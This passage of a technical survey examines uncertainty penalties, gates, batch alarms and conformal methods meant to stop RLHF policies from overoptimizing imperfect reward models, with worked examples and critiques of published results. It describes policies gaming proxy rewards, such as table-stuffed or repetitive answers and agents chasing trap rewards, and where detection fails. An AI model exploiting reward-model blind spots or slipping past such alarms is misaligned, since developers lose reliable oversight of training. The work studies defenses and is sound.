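| (1, 0), specific | 0.95 | 0.73 | 0.90 |
| (1, 3), specific and full of tables | 0.95 | −2.1 | −8.1 |
| (4, 0), very specific | 3.8 | 2.9 | 3.0 |

Both rules greatly lower the score of the table-filled response and still rank the very specific one highest. They differ more when a policy keeps extrapolating. A response at (t, 0) has a reward of 0.95t and a standard deviation of 0.22t, so the standard deviation rule gives a penalized reward of (0.95 − 0.22k)t. Unless k is above about 4.4, this keeps rising with specificity, however far the response goes beyond the training data. The variance rule gives 0.95t − kt²/21, which for k = 1 peaks near t = 10 and then falls. With a linear reward head, only the variance rule ensures that extrapolating further eventually lowers the penalized reward at every k.

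The variance rule is also less affected by the arbitrary constant that all responses to a prompt share. If feature two describes the prompt, as in the earlier example, the penalties on (1, 3) and (4, 3) differ by only 0.12 points under the standard deviation rule, compared with 0.65 without the prompt feature. Their variances differ by 0.71 either way, because the prompt adds the same 9 to both. The 9 cancels exactly here because the uncertainty about the prompt is independent of the rest. The constant doesn't cancel under the minimum rule, where one ensemble member with a much lower constant for a prompt would determine nearly every score for that prompt.

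### One formula behind the rules

These rules began as heuristics. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive them from a single formula. Imagine an adversary who wants a response's reward to look as low as possible. The posterior gives the reward r a distribution p, and the adversary may replace p with any other distribution Q, at a price of β for every nat of KL divergence from p. (This β has nothing to do with the coefficient in the overoptimization curves.) The effective reward is the lowest total the adversary can reach:

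r̃ = min over Q of { E_Q[r] + β · KL(Q ‖ p) }.

To find it, define the tilted distribution

Q*(r) = p(r) · e^(−r/β) / E_p[e^(−r/β)],

which moves probability from high rewards to low ones. Substituting this definition into the KL term gives

E_Q[r] + β · KL(Q ‖ p) = β · KL(Q ‖ Q*) − β log E_p[e^(−r/β)].

Only the first term on the right depends on Q, and it reaches its minimum of zero at Q = Q*. Therefore

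r̃ = −β log E_p[e^(−r/β)].

When β is very large, the adversary can't afford to change anything, and r̃ is the mean. As β approaches zero, changes become free, the adversary puts all the probability on the lowest score, and r̃ becomes the ensemble minimum. In between, a series expansion gives

r̃ = μ − s²/(2β) + κ₃/(6β²) − …,

where κ₃ is the third central moment, which is negative when a few scores lie far below the rest. For a Gaussian, every term after the second is zero, which leaves the variance rule with k = 1/(2β).

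The standard deviation rule is not in their list, but a small change to the game produces it. Lowering the mean of a Gaussian with standard deviation s by m produces a KL divergence of m²/(2s²) nats from the original. If the adversary has a fixed limit of ρ nats per response instead of a penalty, it can lower the mean by at most m = s√(2ρ), so k = √(2ρ). A k of 1 corresponds to a limit of half a nat, and a k of 3 to 4.5 nats.

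The Gaussian shortcut fails, for example, when eight members of an ensemble of ten score a response 2 and the other two score it −1. The mean is 1.4 and the variance, dividing by nine, is 1.6.

| β | Weight on the two low scores | Exact effective reward | Gaussian rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 25% | 1.32 | 1.32 |
| 1 | 83% | 0.43 | 0.60 |
| 0.25 | Over 99.9% | −0.60 | −1.8 |
| 0.1 | Over 99.9% | −0.84 | −6.6 |

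At β = 1, the Gaussian rule lowers the reward too little because it doesn't account for the skew in the members' disagreement. At β = 0.25, it lowers the reward too much. Its value of −1.8 is below every member's score, so no weighted average of the ten scores could produce it.

Hahami and colleagues nevertheless recommend the Gaussian rule as the default for small ensembles, since five scores give little information about the shape of a distribution. With few members, the exact formula also gives an effective reward that is too high on average. Suppose a fifth of all possible reward models would score a response −1 and the rest would score it 2. An ensemble of five then has a 33 percent chance of containing none of the models that would score it −1, in which case the response's effective reward would be 2 at every β.

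A Bayesian last layer or Laplace-LoRA avoids this sampling problem because it gives μ and s directly, and the Gaussian rule is then exact for the resulting posterior. But that posterior is Gaussian by construction, so it can't represent a split like eight against two.

Bayes' rule by itself doesn't call for a penalty of any size. If the posterior were right, μ would be the expected gold reward given all the evidence, and picking the response with the highest μ would give the best average result even among 12,500 candidates. Hahami and colleagues show that another standard derivation, which treats finding a good policy as a problem of Bayesian inference, even turns the sign around:

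r̃ = +β log E_p[e^(r/β)].

In the example this gives 1.79 at β = 1, so disagreement would raise the reward. Pessimism therefore requires a further assumption, either that the posterior is wrong in a harmful direction or that very bad responses matter more than very good ones. When a penalty raises the average gold reward in an experiment, we learn that the reward model tends to overrate the responses it is uncertain about.

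### Penalties from ensembles

The first experiments used ensembles. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) trained five proxy reward models on the same comparisons with different random seeds. A 7-billion-parameter gold model labeled the comparisons, and in one version of the experiment they flipped a quarter of the labels to imitate human disagreement. They then compared the ensemble mean, the minimum rule and the variance rule.

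In best-of-n sampling, all three rules beat a single reward model, by up to about 30 percent in final gold reward with clean labels and 75 percent with noisy ones. The mean contains no penalty, so a good part of the gain must come from averaging out individual models' errors. The penalties clearly helped with noisy labels, where the mean eventually overoptimized and the other two rules did not.

With PPO, the minimum and variance rules reduced overoptimization but stopped it only when combined with a small KL penalty, with a coefficient of 0.01. A single reward model needed a coefficient of 0.2, which limited its gold reward considerably. Coste and colleagues also found that, with noisy labels, the variance among the five ensemble members rose by about 150 percent when the policy optimized the mean, but by only about 20 percent under the variance rule. The variance penalty evidently changed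 which responses the policy wrote, not just the rewards they received.

In *Uncertainty-Penalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Diverse Reward LoRA Ensembles*, Zhai, Zhang and colleagues (2024) used LoRA adapters instead of full models and the standard deviation instead of the variance. They argue for an uncertainty penalty because the KL penalty can favor bad responses. If a bad response has become less likely since training began, its KL penalty is negative, which acts as a bonus when the policy samples it. An uncertainty penalty doesn't depend on how likely the response has become.

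The members of ordinary LoRA ensembles were too similar to help much. Their disagreement rose quickly as the policy moved from 0 to 50 nats of KL, and after that it barely distinguished good responses from those of an overoptimized policy. Zhai and colleagues added a training term that pushes the adapters' matrices apart, which made disagreement rise gradually over the whole range. In a summarization task with four random seeds, training on the mean reward of this more diverse ensemble still led to overoptimization, while training on the penalized reward did not.

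The calibration results are harder to use. The expected calibration error (ECE) was between 0.48 and 0.52 for every method, including those with 70 percent accuracy, probably because comparisons were grouped by the reward of the preferred response minus that of the rejected one. If the grouping keeps the sign of this difference, every group is either entirely right or entirely wrong, and the ECE is almost inevitably near 0.5.

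Both projects lower each response's reward separately. *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation* (2024) introduces AdvPO, which instead optimizes the policy against the worst reward function in a set of plausible ones, so the same pessimistic function has to apply to all responses. AdvPO computes uncertainty from the last layer of an already trained reward model, which takes less computation than using an ensemble.

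That makes the penalty milder. Suppose that, relative to reference answers, half of a policy's responses use three units more of tables, half use three units less, and all are one unit more specific. Penalizing each response separately with k = 1 takes 3.0 points off each. But no single reward function can both reward and penalize tables, so the two effects cancel in the average and the worst case takes off only 0.22 points. If all the responses instead use three units more of tables, nothing cancels and the worst case takes off the full 3.0 points, as a penalty for drift should.

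### Laplace-LoRA in best-of-n sampling

*Bayesian Reward Models for LLM Alignment* was the first test of a Laplace-LoRA posterior on reward models. Yang and colleagues used the same set-up as Coste and colleagues. A 1.4-billion-parameter policy generated two responses to each training prompt, a 7-billion-parameter gold model picked the better one, and a 70-million-parameter proxy was trained on those choices. The policy then generated 12,500 responses to each of 1,000 new prompts. Yang and colleagues selected among these with and without a penalty for uncertainty, and scored the selected responses with the gold model. Generating and scoring that many responses had taken Coste and colleagues about 700 hours on A100 GPUs.

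Without a penalty, the gold reward rose with n but began to fall at very large n. With either the standard deviation or the variance rule, the gold reward was considerably higher at very large n. The penalty also grew in that range, as expected if the selected responses were becoming less familiar to the reward model. The two rules performed about equally, though the variance rule was perhaps slightly better at smaller n. In a later version of the paper, a single Laplace reward model with a penalty also did better than an ensemble, and combining Laplace-LoRA with an ensemble did better still.

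These are the most encouraging results for a weight posterior in this setting. The Laplace penalty doesn't change the mean reward, so the gain over the unpenalized model can't come from averaging, as some of an ensemble's gain does. But the paper shows the gains only as curves, so their size is hard to state. At n = 12,500, each prompt also has only one winner, so the end of each curve is based on 1,000 responses.

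The larger limitation is that the experiment kept the policy fixed. The reward model learned from samples of the same policy that wrote all the candidates, on prompts from the same collection, so best-of-n sampling could only pick unusual responses from a familiar distribution. Coste and colleagues' full training set contains about 92,000 responses, and a set of that size should include roughly seven as extreme as the best of 12,500. After long reinforcement learning, a policy can write text that its starting version would essentially never produce, and the training set would contain nothing comparable. The experiment therefore shows that the posterior can improve selection among familiar responses, but not whether the error bars widen soon enough when the policy drifts.

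The later version's conclusion appears to answer this. It claims that the benefit also holds in RLHF, with the highest gold reward of any method when there is no KL penalty, but the paper reports no results to support the claim. It shows an ordinary reward model failing under RLHF, in the run that produced the repetitive answer about compliance and integrity, but no policy trained with the Laplace penalty. The appendix section introduced as giving details of the RLHF experiments covers only supervised fine-tuning and reward-model training. Until someone publishes an RLHF run with the penalty, the claim deserves little weight.

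### Prediction error in place of a posterior

More recent work suggests that a penalty may not need a posterior. Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, borrow a technique from exploration in reinforcement learning, where an agent earns a bonus for reaching states it can't predict well, and reverse the sign. They take the features from an intermediate layer of the reward model and train a second, smaller network to predict them on ordinary responses from the policy. On a familiar response the second network predicts well. On a strange one it errs, and the squared error becomes the penalty:

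penalized reward = r − λ · ‖predicted features − actual features‖².

Here λ plays the role of k. The method needs no preference labels, no gradients at test time and no repeated sampling.

Yu and colleagues had a 3-billion-parameter Llama model answer questions with checkable answers, and used an open reward model from the OpenAssistant project to choose among up to 512 attempts. They trained the predictor only on GSM8K (grade-school math problems) and tested it on GSM8K, MATH500 (harder math problems) and BIG-Bench Hard (a mix of hard reasoning tasks). Each cell gives the peak accuracy over all sample sizes, followed by the accuracy with 512 attempts.

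| Test set | Reward alone | Reward and penalty | Penalty alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 79.3%, then 71.5% | 82.6%, then 81.1% | 81.3%, then 80.3% |
| MATH500 | 11.5%, then 8.5% | 12.3%, then 10.1% | 13.6%, then 11.9% |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 17.3%, then 1.7% | 18.5%, then 11.0% | 22.9%, then 22.1% |

With 512 attempts, the penalty recovered 9.6 points on GSM8K. The paper's larger headline figure of 15.5 percent compares the penalized method's peak with the plain reward's final value. The text also describes accuracy as rising steadily with the number of attempts, but the table shows a fall of 1.5 points from the peak.

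The last column shows the results of ignoring the reward and choosing the most predictable response. This lowered the score by less than a point on GSM8K and was the best method on the two unfamiliar sets. Yu and colleagues explain that the reward model's learned shortcuts mislead it on problems much harder than those it trained on. That is plausible, but it means most of the benefit came from preferring typical answers and little from identifying which reward scores to trust.

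Part of the penalty's benefit may come from formatting. In one of the paper's examples, the reward model ranked a wordy, wrong solution first of 1,000, and the penalty moved it to 996th. The solution also lacked the required answer line, which Yu and colleagues think probably raised its penalty. The penalty moved a short, correct and properly formatted solution to another problem from 976th to first. A rule that checked for the answer line might have achieved some of the same improvement.

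Two comparisons support the idea that the reward model's features matter. Predicting the features of a random network, which is the standard version of the technique, reached at most 74.9 percent accuracy with 512 attempts. Full-sized predictors reproduced the features with about half the error of lightweight ones but ended with lower accuracy (78 to 80 percent, compared with 81 to 82), apparently because a powerful predictor also reproduces the features of strange responses.

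Prediction error and posterior variance measure different things. Suppose the policy often writes tables, but the two responses in every training comparison use them equally. Posterior variance would stay high, because no comparison shows whether tables are good. Prediction error would not penalize tables, because the predictor has seen many of them. If the comparisons have instead tested a feature thoroughly but the starting policy rarely shows it, prediction error would penalize responses that the reward model can score reliably.

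### Dividing the reward by its uncertainty

Singha (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking*, divides instead of subtracting. Five value estimators give an expected return μ for each action and a standard deviation s_m. Three simulated annotators rate the same action, and their ratings have a standard deviation s_h. The agent then chooses the action with the highest

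score = μ / (1 + λ(a·s_m + b·s_h)),

where λ sets the overall strength and a and b weight the two sources.

The tests used small grid worlds and simulated robots, with no language model. In a 10-by-10 grid, three trap squares gave a tempting reward that did not reflect the true goal. Over the last 100 training episodes, an ordinary agent entered traps 4,290 times and the discounting agent 274 times. The observed reward per episode averaged 166 for the ordinary agent and 1.2 for the discounting agent. Singha describes this drop as intended, because the agent gives up trap rewards. But reaching the goal by the shortest route would have earned about 8.2 points, so an average of 1.2 suggests that the agent usually avoided the traps without reaching the goal.

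The annotators also made the traps unusually easy to flag as uncertain, because Singha designed one to give erratic ratings specifically on trap squares and another to find those squares moderately appealing. In a smaller grid without the annotators, discounting by the estimators' disagreement alone still reduced trap visits from about 16 per episode to 4, and that result is more relevant to a weight posterior. The paper reports an average remaining gap of 3.2 between observed and true return, but this can't be right. The average returns it gives are 9.1 and −4.0, and the average gap can't be smaller than the 13.1 points between them.

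Division would be a poor choice for reward models trained on comparisons. Suppose response A has a reward of 3 and an uncertainty of 1, while response B has a reward of 2 and no uncertainty. Dividing each reward by one plus its uncertainty gives 1.5 for A and 2 for B, so B ranks higher. Subtracting five from both rewards changes no predicted preference, but the scores become −1 and −3, so A ranks higher. This happens because dividing a negative reward by a larger number raises it, so uncertainty increases the score. Singha's proofs that the score behaves well assume a positive μ, which comparisons can't guarantee. Subtracting a penalty for uncertainty avoids this problem.

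Annotator disagreement is also mostly aleatoric, so discounting it permanently lowers the reward for any question on which people reasonably differ.

### How large the penalty should be

Hahami and colleagues suggest using the same β by default for the adversary's penalty and the policy's KL penalty. In their theory, this fixes the variance rule at k = 1/(2β), so k needs no separate tuning. They acknowledge that the two constants do different jobs and that they set them equal for simplicity. They report no training runs with this setting.

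Earlier practice gives reason to doubt this default. The KL coefficient of 0.01 in Coste and colleagues' best PPO runs with a variance penalty implies k = 50, but they used k = 0.5 for best-of-n sampling and k = 0.1 in the PPO run where they tracked the ensemble's variance. In the ensemble of ten, k = 50 would take 80 points off a response whose scores range from −1 to 2. The exact formula would give that response −0.98, almost the same as the −1 from the minimum rule. So the default is reasonable only when the KL penalty is strong or the error bars are small. Hahami and colleagues suggest that a freely tuned k may be compensating for badly scaled error bars, and that their default makes calibration essential.

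That compensation also limits what penalty experiments can show. If every error bar is half the proper width, doubling k in the standard deviation rule gives the same penalized rewards as correct error bars would. An experiment that tries several values of k and reports the best one can therefore show that the error bars discriminate, but not that they are calibrated. This applies to Yang and colleagues, who show results for k from 1 to 10, and up to 30 in an appendix. Their results get worse when the penalty is very strong, particularly with the standard deviation rule.

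The right k for the variance rule also depends on the reward's scale. Multiplying all rewards by ten multiplies the variance by a hundred, so k has to fall to a tenth to keep the same ranking. The k in the standard deviation rule has no units, so it is easier to reuse with another reward model. Yu and colleagues deal with this by scaling both the reward and the prediction error to a variance of 1 before mixing them. With 512 attempts on GSM8K, accuracy rose from 71.2 percent with no penalty to 76.0 with 40 percent of the weight on the penalty and 81.0 with 80 percent, then fell to 79.8 with the penalty alone.

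Coste and colleagues found that most reasonable values of k worked, and Yu and colleagues also report little sensitivity to k near the optimum. This is reassuring for a fixed policy, but finding a good range still takes gold scores, and the right value may change during training. If the error bars become too narrow as the policy drifts, a k chosen at the start will be too small later, when the penalty matters most.

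### The cost to good but unusual answers

A penalty lowers the reward for unfamiliar responses whether they are good or bad. In the two-feature model, a specific answer in tables at (1, 3) has a penalized reward of −2.1 under the standard deviation rule with k = 1. A vague answer in plain prose at (−1, 0) gets −0.95 − 0.22, or about −1.2. The vague answer is therefore selected, even though its predicted reward before the penalty is almost two points lower. If tables don't affect quality, the penalty has only made the selection worse.

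Reinforcement learning magnifies the effect, because the optimal policy's probabilities depend exponentially on the reward. With a KL weight τ of 1, a penalty of 3.0 points makes table answers about 20 times rarer than without it. With τ = 0.1, the factor is about ten trillion, so tables would vanish from the policy's output, and new comparisons collected from that output would contain no information about them. The error bar behind the penalty would then never shrink unless developers set such answers aside for labeling.

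Zhai and colleagues saw signs of this problem. Their penalized policy reached a lower proxy reward than the unpenalized one, which they attribute to less exploration of unfamiliar responses, both good and bad. The gold reward still improved overall, so in that experiment the penalty excluded more bad responses than good ones. They list excessive caution as a limitation, especially for high-quality outputs close to the training data. Coste and colleagues warn of the same problem with the minimum rule, under which a low score from one ensemble member can override high scores from all the others.

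How much this matters depends on the task. In grade-school mathematics, a capable model's most common solution is usually right, so a strong penalty does little harm. On a problem that the policy solves once in a hundred attempts, the correct solution is atypical, and a penalty based on familiarity would tend to discard it along with the errors. A posterior over the weights may have an advantage here, since an unusual response can still have a narrow error bar if the comparisons have tested the features that determine its reward. None of these experiments measured how often each kind of penalty rejects the best response available.

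## Filtering, rerouting or stopping when uncertainty is high

A gate withholds, replaces or stops using the reward only when uncertainty passes a threshold, so it leaves most rewards unchanged, whereas a penalty changes the reward of every response. Some gates act on a single response, which developers can drop from training or send to a better judge. Others act on the whole run, which developers can stop, roll back to an earlier checkpoint, or pause while they collect labels and retrain the reward model.

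A variance penalty needs error bars of the right size, but a gate can work even if they are all too narrow by the same factor. If every error bar is half the proper width, a penalty whose strength is fixed in advance, like the one Hahami and colleagues propose, is only a quarter of its intended size. A gate that flags anything above the 99th percentile of held-out uncertainty would still flag the same responses, because the threshold shrinks along with the error bars. The gate does need discrimination, meaning that the flagged judgments are wrong more often than the rest, and a threshold that remains sound after the policy has changed.

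### Dropping a response

Many developers now train policies with group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which samples several responses to each prompt. It subtracts the group's average reward from each response's reward and divides the difference by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. The result, called the advantage, determines how strongly training makes that response more or less likely.

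One bad score can distort the advantages of the whole group. Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, give an example in which the prompt asks for a brief, practical tip. A concise, useful response scores 8, while a long one full of bold type and buzzwords scores 20. The four responses average 9, so the good response gets an advantage of −0.15 and the bad one gets 1.66. Dropping the bad response before calculating the average would raise the good one's advantage to about 1.2.

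A dropped response contributes nothing to the update, so training pushes the policy neither toward it nor away from it. Developers could instead penalize the response with a very low reward. *Nemotron-Cascade* (Wang, Lee and colleagues, 2025), an account of how NVIDIA trained a family of reasoning models, describes such a penalty for responses to English prompts that slip into another language. Their reward is set to the lowest in the batch minus 10. This is reasonable for a fault that developers always want to remove, but applied to unfamiliar responses, it would treat a good answer in tables as the worst in the batch. Dropping responses avoids this, but it does nothing to bring back a policy that has already drifted, and it leaves little to train on once the gate flags most responses.

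Pan and colleagues shrink each response's advantage according to the width of its reward interval. Their reward model predicts the quantiles of the ratings a response would receive, so the width mostly reflects aleatoric uncertainty.

### Sending uncertain comparisons to a better judge

Xu and colleagues tested replacing a reward model's judgment with a better one when the reward model is uncertain. They trained a pairwise reward model, starting from Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, on 6,766 human comparisons from the HelpSteer2-Preference dataset. Its SNGP uncertainty score u starts at 1 and rises with distance from the training pairs. When u exceeds a threshold, DeepSeek-R1, a far larger model that reasons at length before answering, makes the comparison instead.

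They tested this on RewardBench and on RM-Bench, a set of 11,943 comparisons designed to expose reward models that favor style over content. As a control, they sent the same number of randomly chosen comparisons to DeepSeek-R1. The table shows accuracy.

| Threshold on u | RewardBench: share sent | By uncertainty | At random | RM-Bench: share sent | By uncertainty | At random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
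| None sent | 0% | 87.3% | 87.3% | 0% | 68.0% | 68.0% |
| 1.45 | 1.9% | 88.0% | 87.2% | 2.0% | 68.7% | 68.5% |
| 1.40 | 9.2% | 89.2% | 87.5% | 10.7% | 71.6% | 70.0% |
| 1.35 | 24.1% | 90.6% | 88.2% | 26.7% | 76.6% | 73.5% |
| 1.30 | 42.5% | 91.6% | 89.1% | 44.1% | 81.9% | 77.1% |
| All sent | 100% | 92.3% | 92.3% | 100% | 88.1% | 88.1% |

At the lowest threshold, routing by uncertainty gained 4.3 of the 5.0 points that separate the reward model from the judge on RewardBench, while random routing gained 1.8. On RM-Bench, routing by uncertainty gained 13.9 of a possible 20.1 points and random routing gained 9.1. The uncertain comparisons also took DeepSeek-R1 longer, which suggests they were harder. Even so, routing by uncertainty took 245 seconds to reach 89.2 percent on RewardBench, while random routing took 541 seconds to reach 89.1 percent.

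These gains did not require uncertainty to separate correct from incorrect judgments very well. Xu and colleagues report that accuracy falls as uncertainty rises, with p-values below 10⁻²⁹ on RewardBench and 10⁻¹³⁶ on RM-Bench. But with thousands of comparisons, even a modest relationship produces p-values this small. If they calculated the p-values from individual pairs, the corresponding AUROCs are only about 0.68 and 0.64.

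Some of that discrimination may also come from telling subjects apart rather than telling right judgments from wrong ones. On RM-Bench, the reward model was 59.5 percent accurate in mathematics and 54.2 percent in code, while the judge, DeepSeek-R1, scored 95.7 and 87.8. A crude rule that sent every mathematics and coding question to the judge would have reached about 85.5 percent overall, although it might have needed more calls. On RewardBench's safety questions, random routing did better than routing by uncertainty, at 91.6 percent against 90.0. The chat questions are better evidence for the method, because the combination scored 98.3 percent on them, above both the reward model alone (95.8) and the judge alone (95.5). The gate must therefore have sent many of the reward model's errors to the judge while keeping comparisons that the judge would have got wrong.

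The gains were smaller when Xu and colleagues used the system to train policies. They sampled four responses to each of about 20,000 prompts and computed each response's advantage from its estimated reward differences with the other three. On Arena-Hard, which measures how often a policy's responses to difficult prompts are judged better than a baseline model's, the win rate was 28.1 percent after training without the judge. It was 29.8 percent when the router sent 18.3 percent of the comparisons to the judge, and 28.5 percent when a similar share was sent at random. On AlpacaEval 2.0, the length-corrected win rates were 25.4 percent without the judge, 26.5 percent with the router and 26.0 percent with random selection.

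Differences this small could be chance. In another run, sending a random 6.4 percent of comparisons to the judge produced an Arena-Hard win rate of 26.5 percent, lower than with no judge at all. A better judge seems unlikely to do harm, so variation between runs is probably about as large as the reported gain.

How the router combines the two sources may also matter. DeepSeek-R1 outputs only a preference or a tie, so Xu and colleagues convert each verdict into a reward difference by assuming that it is right with probability 1 − ε. With ε = 0.01, for example, each preference would count as a lead of 4.6 points. The comparisons that the reward model was least sure about can then have the most influence on training, which is fine only if the judge is reliable on them.

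*Reason Only When Needed* (2026) describes an alternative to a separate judge, in which the reward model writes out its reasoning only when its internal uncertainty is high. This saves computation in the same way, but the model that was uncertain still makes the judgment.

### A batch alarm

Individual flags are noisy, so deciding whether to stop a run calls for a count. Suppose developers set a threshold at the 99th percentile of uncertainty on held-out responses from the starting policy. In a batch of 512 responses from an unchanged policy, about 5.1 should exceed it, with a standard deviation of

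√(512 × 0.01 × 0.99) = 2.25.

Twelve flagged responses is therefore about three standard deviations above the mean. A batch would have 12 or more about 0.6 percent of the time, or once in 160 batches. A normal distribution would give once in 740, but the count of a rare event has a longer upper tail. The run in *Nemotron-Cascade* took about 800 steps, so an alarm that checked one batch per step would go off about five times even if nothing changed. Requiring 12 or more flags in two successive batches would reduce the chance of any false alarm during the run to about 3 percent.

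If the policy's true share of flagged responses doubles to 2 percent, a single batch triggers the alarm about a third of the time, and at 4 percent it almost always does.

The calculation assumes that the 512 responses are independent, which they often aren't. A batch might contain eight responses to each of 64 prompts, and an unusual prompt may make all eight uncertain. In the extreme case, where either all eight responses to a prompt are flagged or none are, two unusual prompts are enough for an alarm, and the false-alarm rate rises from 0.6 to 13 percent. To avoid this, developers can build held-out batches with the same structure, count the flags in each and set the alarm threshold from those counts. They also need many held-out responses. With 1,000 of them, the share of responses above the estimated 99th percentile typically differs from the intended 1 percent by about 0.3 percentage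 points.

A high count shows that the policy's responses have moved to where the posterior is wide, but the reward model may not be making more mistakes there. Like the Mahalanobis outlier proportion, the count can rise when the policy writes good tables and stay flat when it writes repetition that the reward model encodes as detail.

Nguyen, Shui and colleagues (2025), in *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels*, try to build an alarm that responds only to harmful shifts. Their classifier has a Bayesian last layer. For each new batch, they draw many sets of outputs from the posterior and measure how often each set's answers differ from the model's usual answers. The largest disagreement rate is the batch's score. They calculate the same score for many batches resampled from held-out data and sound the alarm if the new batch's score is above a high percentile of those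 scores.

For a reward model, this would count how often posterior draws reverse a preference instead of measuring the posterior's width. In the two-feature model, about 38 percent of draws would rank the table-filled response (1, 3) below a plain one, so it would add to the alarm. The very specific response (4, 0) has a wider error bar than (1, 0), but its lead is larger in the same proportion, so almost no draws would reverse either preference. An alarm based on reversals would miss a policy that keeps extrapolating in a direction the comparisons tested.

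Nguyen and colleagues tested their alarm on three datasets where accuracy was known to fall, allowing false alarms 10 percent of the time. With 50 inputs per batch, it detected the drop in 69 percent of trials on heart disease records, 74 percent on CIFAR-10.1 photographs and 99 percent on images of lymph node tissue. With 10 inputs, the rates were 38, 40 and 89 percent. The heart disease results varied widely between runs, with a standard deviation of 33 points at 50 inputs. On hospital records from later years, where accuracy hardly changed, the alarm rarely went off, as intended.

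These results are promising, but the way Nguyen and colleagues measured disagreement would cause trouble in reward modeling. Draws from a Bayesian last layer mostly agreed with one another, so they added variety by sampling each draw's answer according to its predicted probability. When two responses are equally good and the model gives each even odds of being better, the sampled answers disagree half the time. As a policy improves and its responses become more alike in quality, an alarm based on this disagreement could go off because the comparisons are close rather than because the reward model is outside its region of competence.

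### Conformal thresholds

Conformal prediction uses held-out data to choose a threshold with a guaranteed limit on how often new responses from the same source will exceed it. Suppose developers have uncertainty scores for 999 calibration responses and use the 990th smallest as the threshold. If a new response comes from the same source, its score is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the combined ranking. The new score therefore has a 1 percent chance of exceeding the threshold, whatever the distribution of scores.

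That only controls false alarms. To get a guarantee about the reward model's errors, developers need gold rewards for the calibration pairs. For each pair they divide the size of the error in the predicted reward difference by the posterior's standard deviation s. If q is the conformal threshold for 90 percent of these ratios, the interval

μ ± q·s

contains the true difference for at least 90 percent of new pairs. With a correct Gaussian posterior, q would be about 1.64. With error bars of half the proper width it would come out at about 3.3, which repairs the scale. The guarantee covers only the average over all pairs, so opposite errors on tables and prose can still cancel out.

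Both guarantees require exchangeable data, meaning that shuffling the calibration and new responses would not change their joint probability. Prinster, Stanton and colleagues (2024) explain in *Conformal Validity Guarantees Exist for Any Data Distribution* that systems that choose their own data violate this requirement, because their choices shift the distribution. The coverage theorem of Pan and colleagues assumes that the policy's responses are exchangeable with the calibration data, so it holds for the starting policy but gives no assurance once the policy drifts.

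*Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* (2019) partly solves this by giving each calibration example a weight equal to how much more likely its input has become under the new distribution. The method assumes that the relation between inputs and labels stays the same, which is reasonable here because the gold reward of a given response doesn't depend on which policy wrote it.

Optimization makes the new distribution depend on the training data, a complication that *Conformal Prediction for the Design Problem* (Fannjiang, Bates and colleagues, 2022) calls feedback covariate shift. In its example, a protein engineer trains a model on measured proteins and then uses it to design new ones. Fully accounting for the dependence requires working out the design distribution again for slightly different training sets, once for every training example and every possible label of the new protein.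 For a reward model trained on 90,000 comparisons, this would take at least 90,000 retrainings, each followed by policy optimization.

Data splitting removes most of this work. If developers set aside calibration pairs that play no part in training the reward model or the policy, they can treat the final policy as fixed and use ordinary weights. They can't use the same pairs to decide when to stop, because the choice of policy would then depend on them. Prinster and colleagues extend the theory to repeated rounds of data collection and show that valid weights exist in principle for any joint distribution with a density. The general formula takes factorial time and requires knowing that density, so they derive practical versions for particular cases. *Unifying Different Theories of Conformal Prediction* (2025) places the ordinary, weighted and feedback versions in one framework, where they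 differ in the probability of each ordering of the data.

For language models the weights are easy to calculate, because both policies assign a probability to every response, but they can get very large. Suppose the policy has moved 8.4 nats from where it started. A typical new response is then e^8.4, or about 4,400, times as likely as it was under the starting policy. These ratios average 1 under the starting policy, so 1,000 calibration responses have a total weight of about 1,000. The new response therefore accounts for 82 percent of the combined weight. Because the method has to allow for any value of its unknown error, every interval with more than about 18 percent confidence is infinitely wide.

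At 8.4 nats, a 90 percent interval of finite width would require about 40,000 calibration responses with gold labels, and at 20 nats it would require over 4 billion. An infinite interval contains the true value but is useless for ranking responses. A Laplace posterior would give a finite error bar in the same situation, but with no guarantee that it is wide enough.

### Limiting how far the policy can move

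Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Policy Control*, turn the problem around and ask how far a policy can move before its risk exceeds a stated tolerance. They mix the starting policy π₀ and the optimized policy π by capping how much more likely any response can become:

π_β(y | x) ∝ min(π(y | x), β · π₀(y | x)).

A small β gives almost the starting policy, and a large β gives the optimized policy. The method increases β step by step, estimates the risk at each value by reweighting calibration data from the starting policy, and stops before the estimate exceeds the risk tolerance. It samples from the capped policy by generating responses from one of the two policies and rejecting some at random.

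Their experiments did not involve reward models, but the method fits the definition of a region of competence closely. The risk would be the probability that the reward model's comparison is wrong, and the tolerance could be 10 percent. Suppose developers have 1,000 labeled comparisons between responses from the starting policy, and the reward model gets 5 percent of them wrong. Consider new comparisons in which one response comes from the capped policy and the other from the starting policy. The method counts the unseen comparison as a certain error with the largest possible weight w, so the condition is

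(50 + w) / (1,000 + w) ≤ 0.10,

which gives w ≤ 55. No response can become more than 55 times as likely, and the KL divergence can be at most log 55, or 4.0 nats. This assumes that the reward model's weighted error rate does not rise at all as the policy moves. Ten times as many labels would permit only 2.3 nats more. Gao and colleagues took best-of-n to about 10 nats and reinforcement learning much further, so a guarantee of this kind covers only mild optimization.

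In the experiment closest to language modeling, Prinster and colleagues trained a 14-million-parameter model to improve synthetic sequences meant to resemble biological ones. The share of invalid sequences soon passed 80 percent without control, but the method kept it near the chosen limit. Moderate limits also gave slightly better final sequences, probably because the model wasted fewer attempts.

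The guarantee holds on average over prompts, not for each individual response, and it assumes that the mix of prompts stays the same. The exact weights are too hard to compute when data come from several rounds, so Prinster and colleagues approximate them. Their proof therefore does not strictly cover the procedure they ran, although the measured risks stayed under control.

### Stopping and relabeling

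An alarm usually comes some time after the problem began, so developers should save checkpoints and return to one from before it. The timing doesn't have to be precise. On the best-of-n curve that Gao and colleagues fitted, stopping anywhere between a quarter and 2.25 times the KL of the peak keeps at least three quarters of the maximum gain in gold reward. On their reinforcement learning curve, the range is about one seventh to three times the KL of the peak. A rough alarm could therefore be useful if it goes off within this range, and not only once the responses have become absurd.

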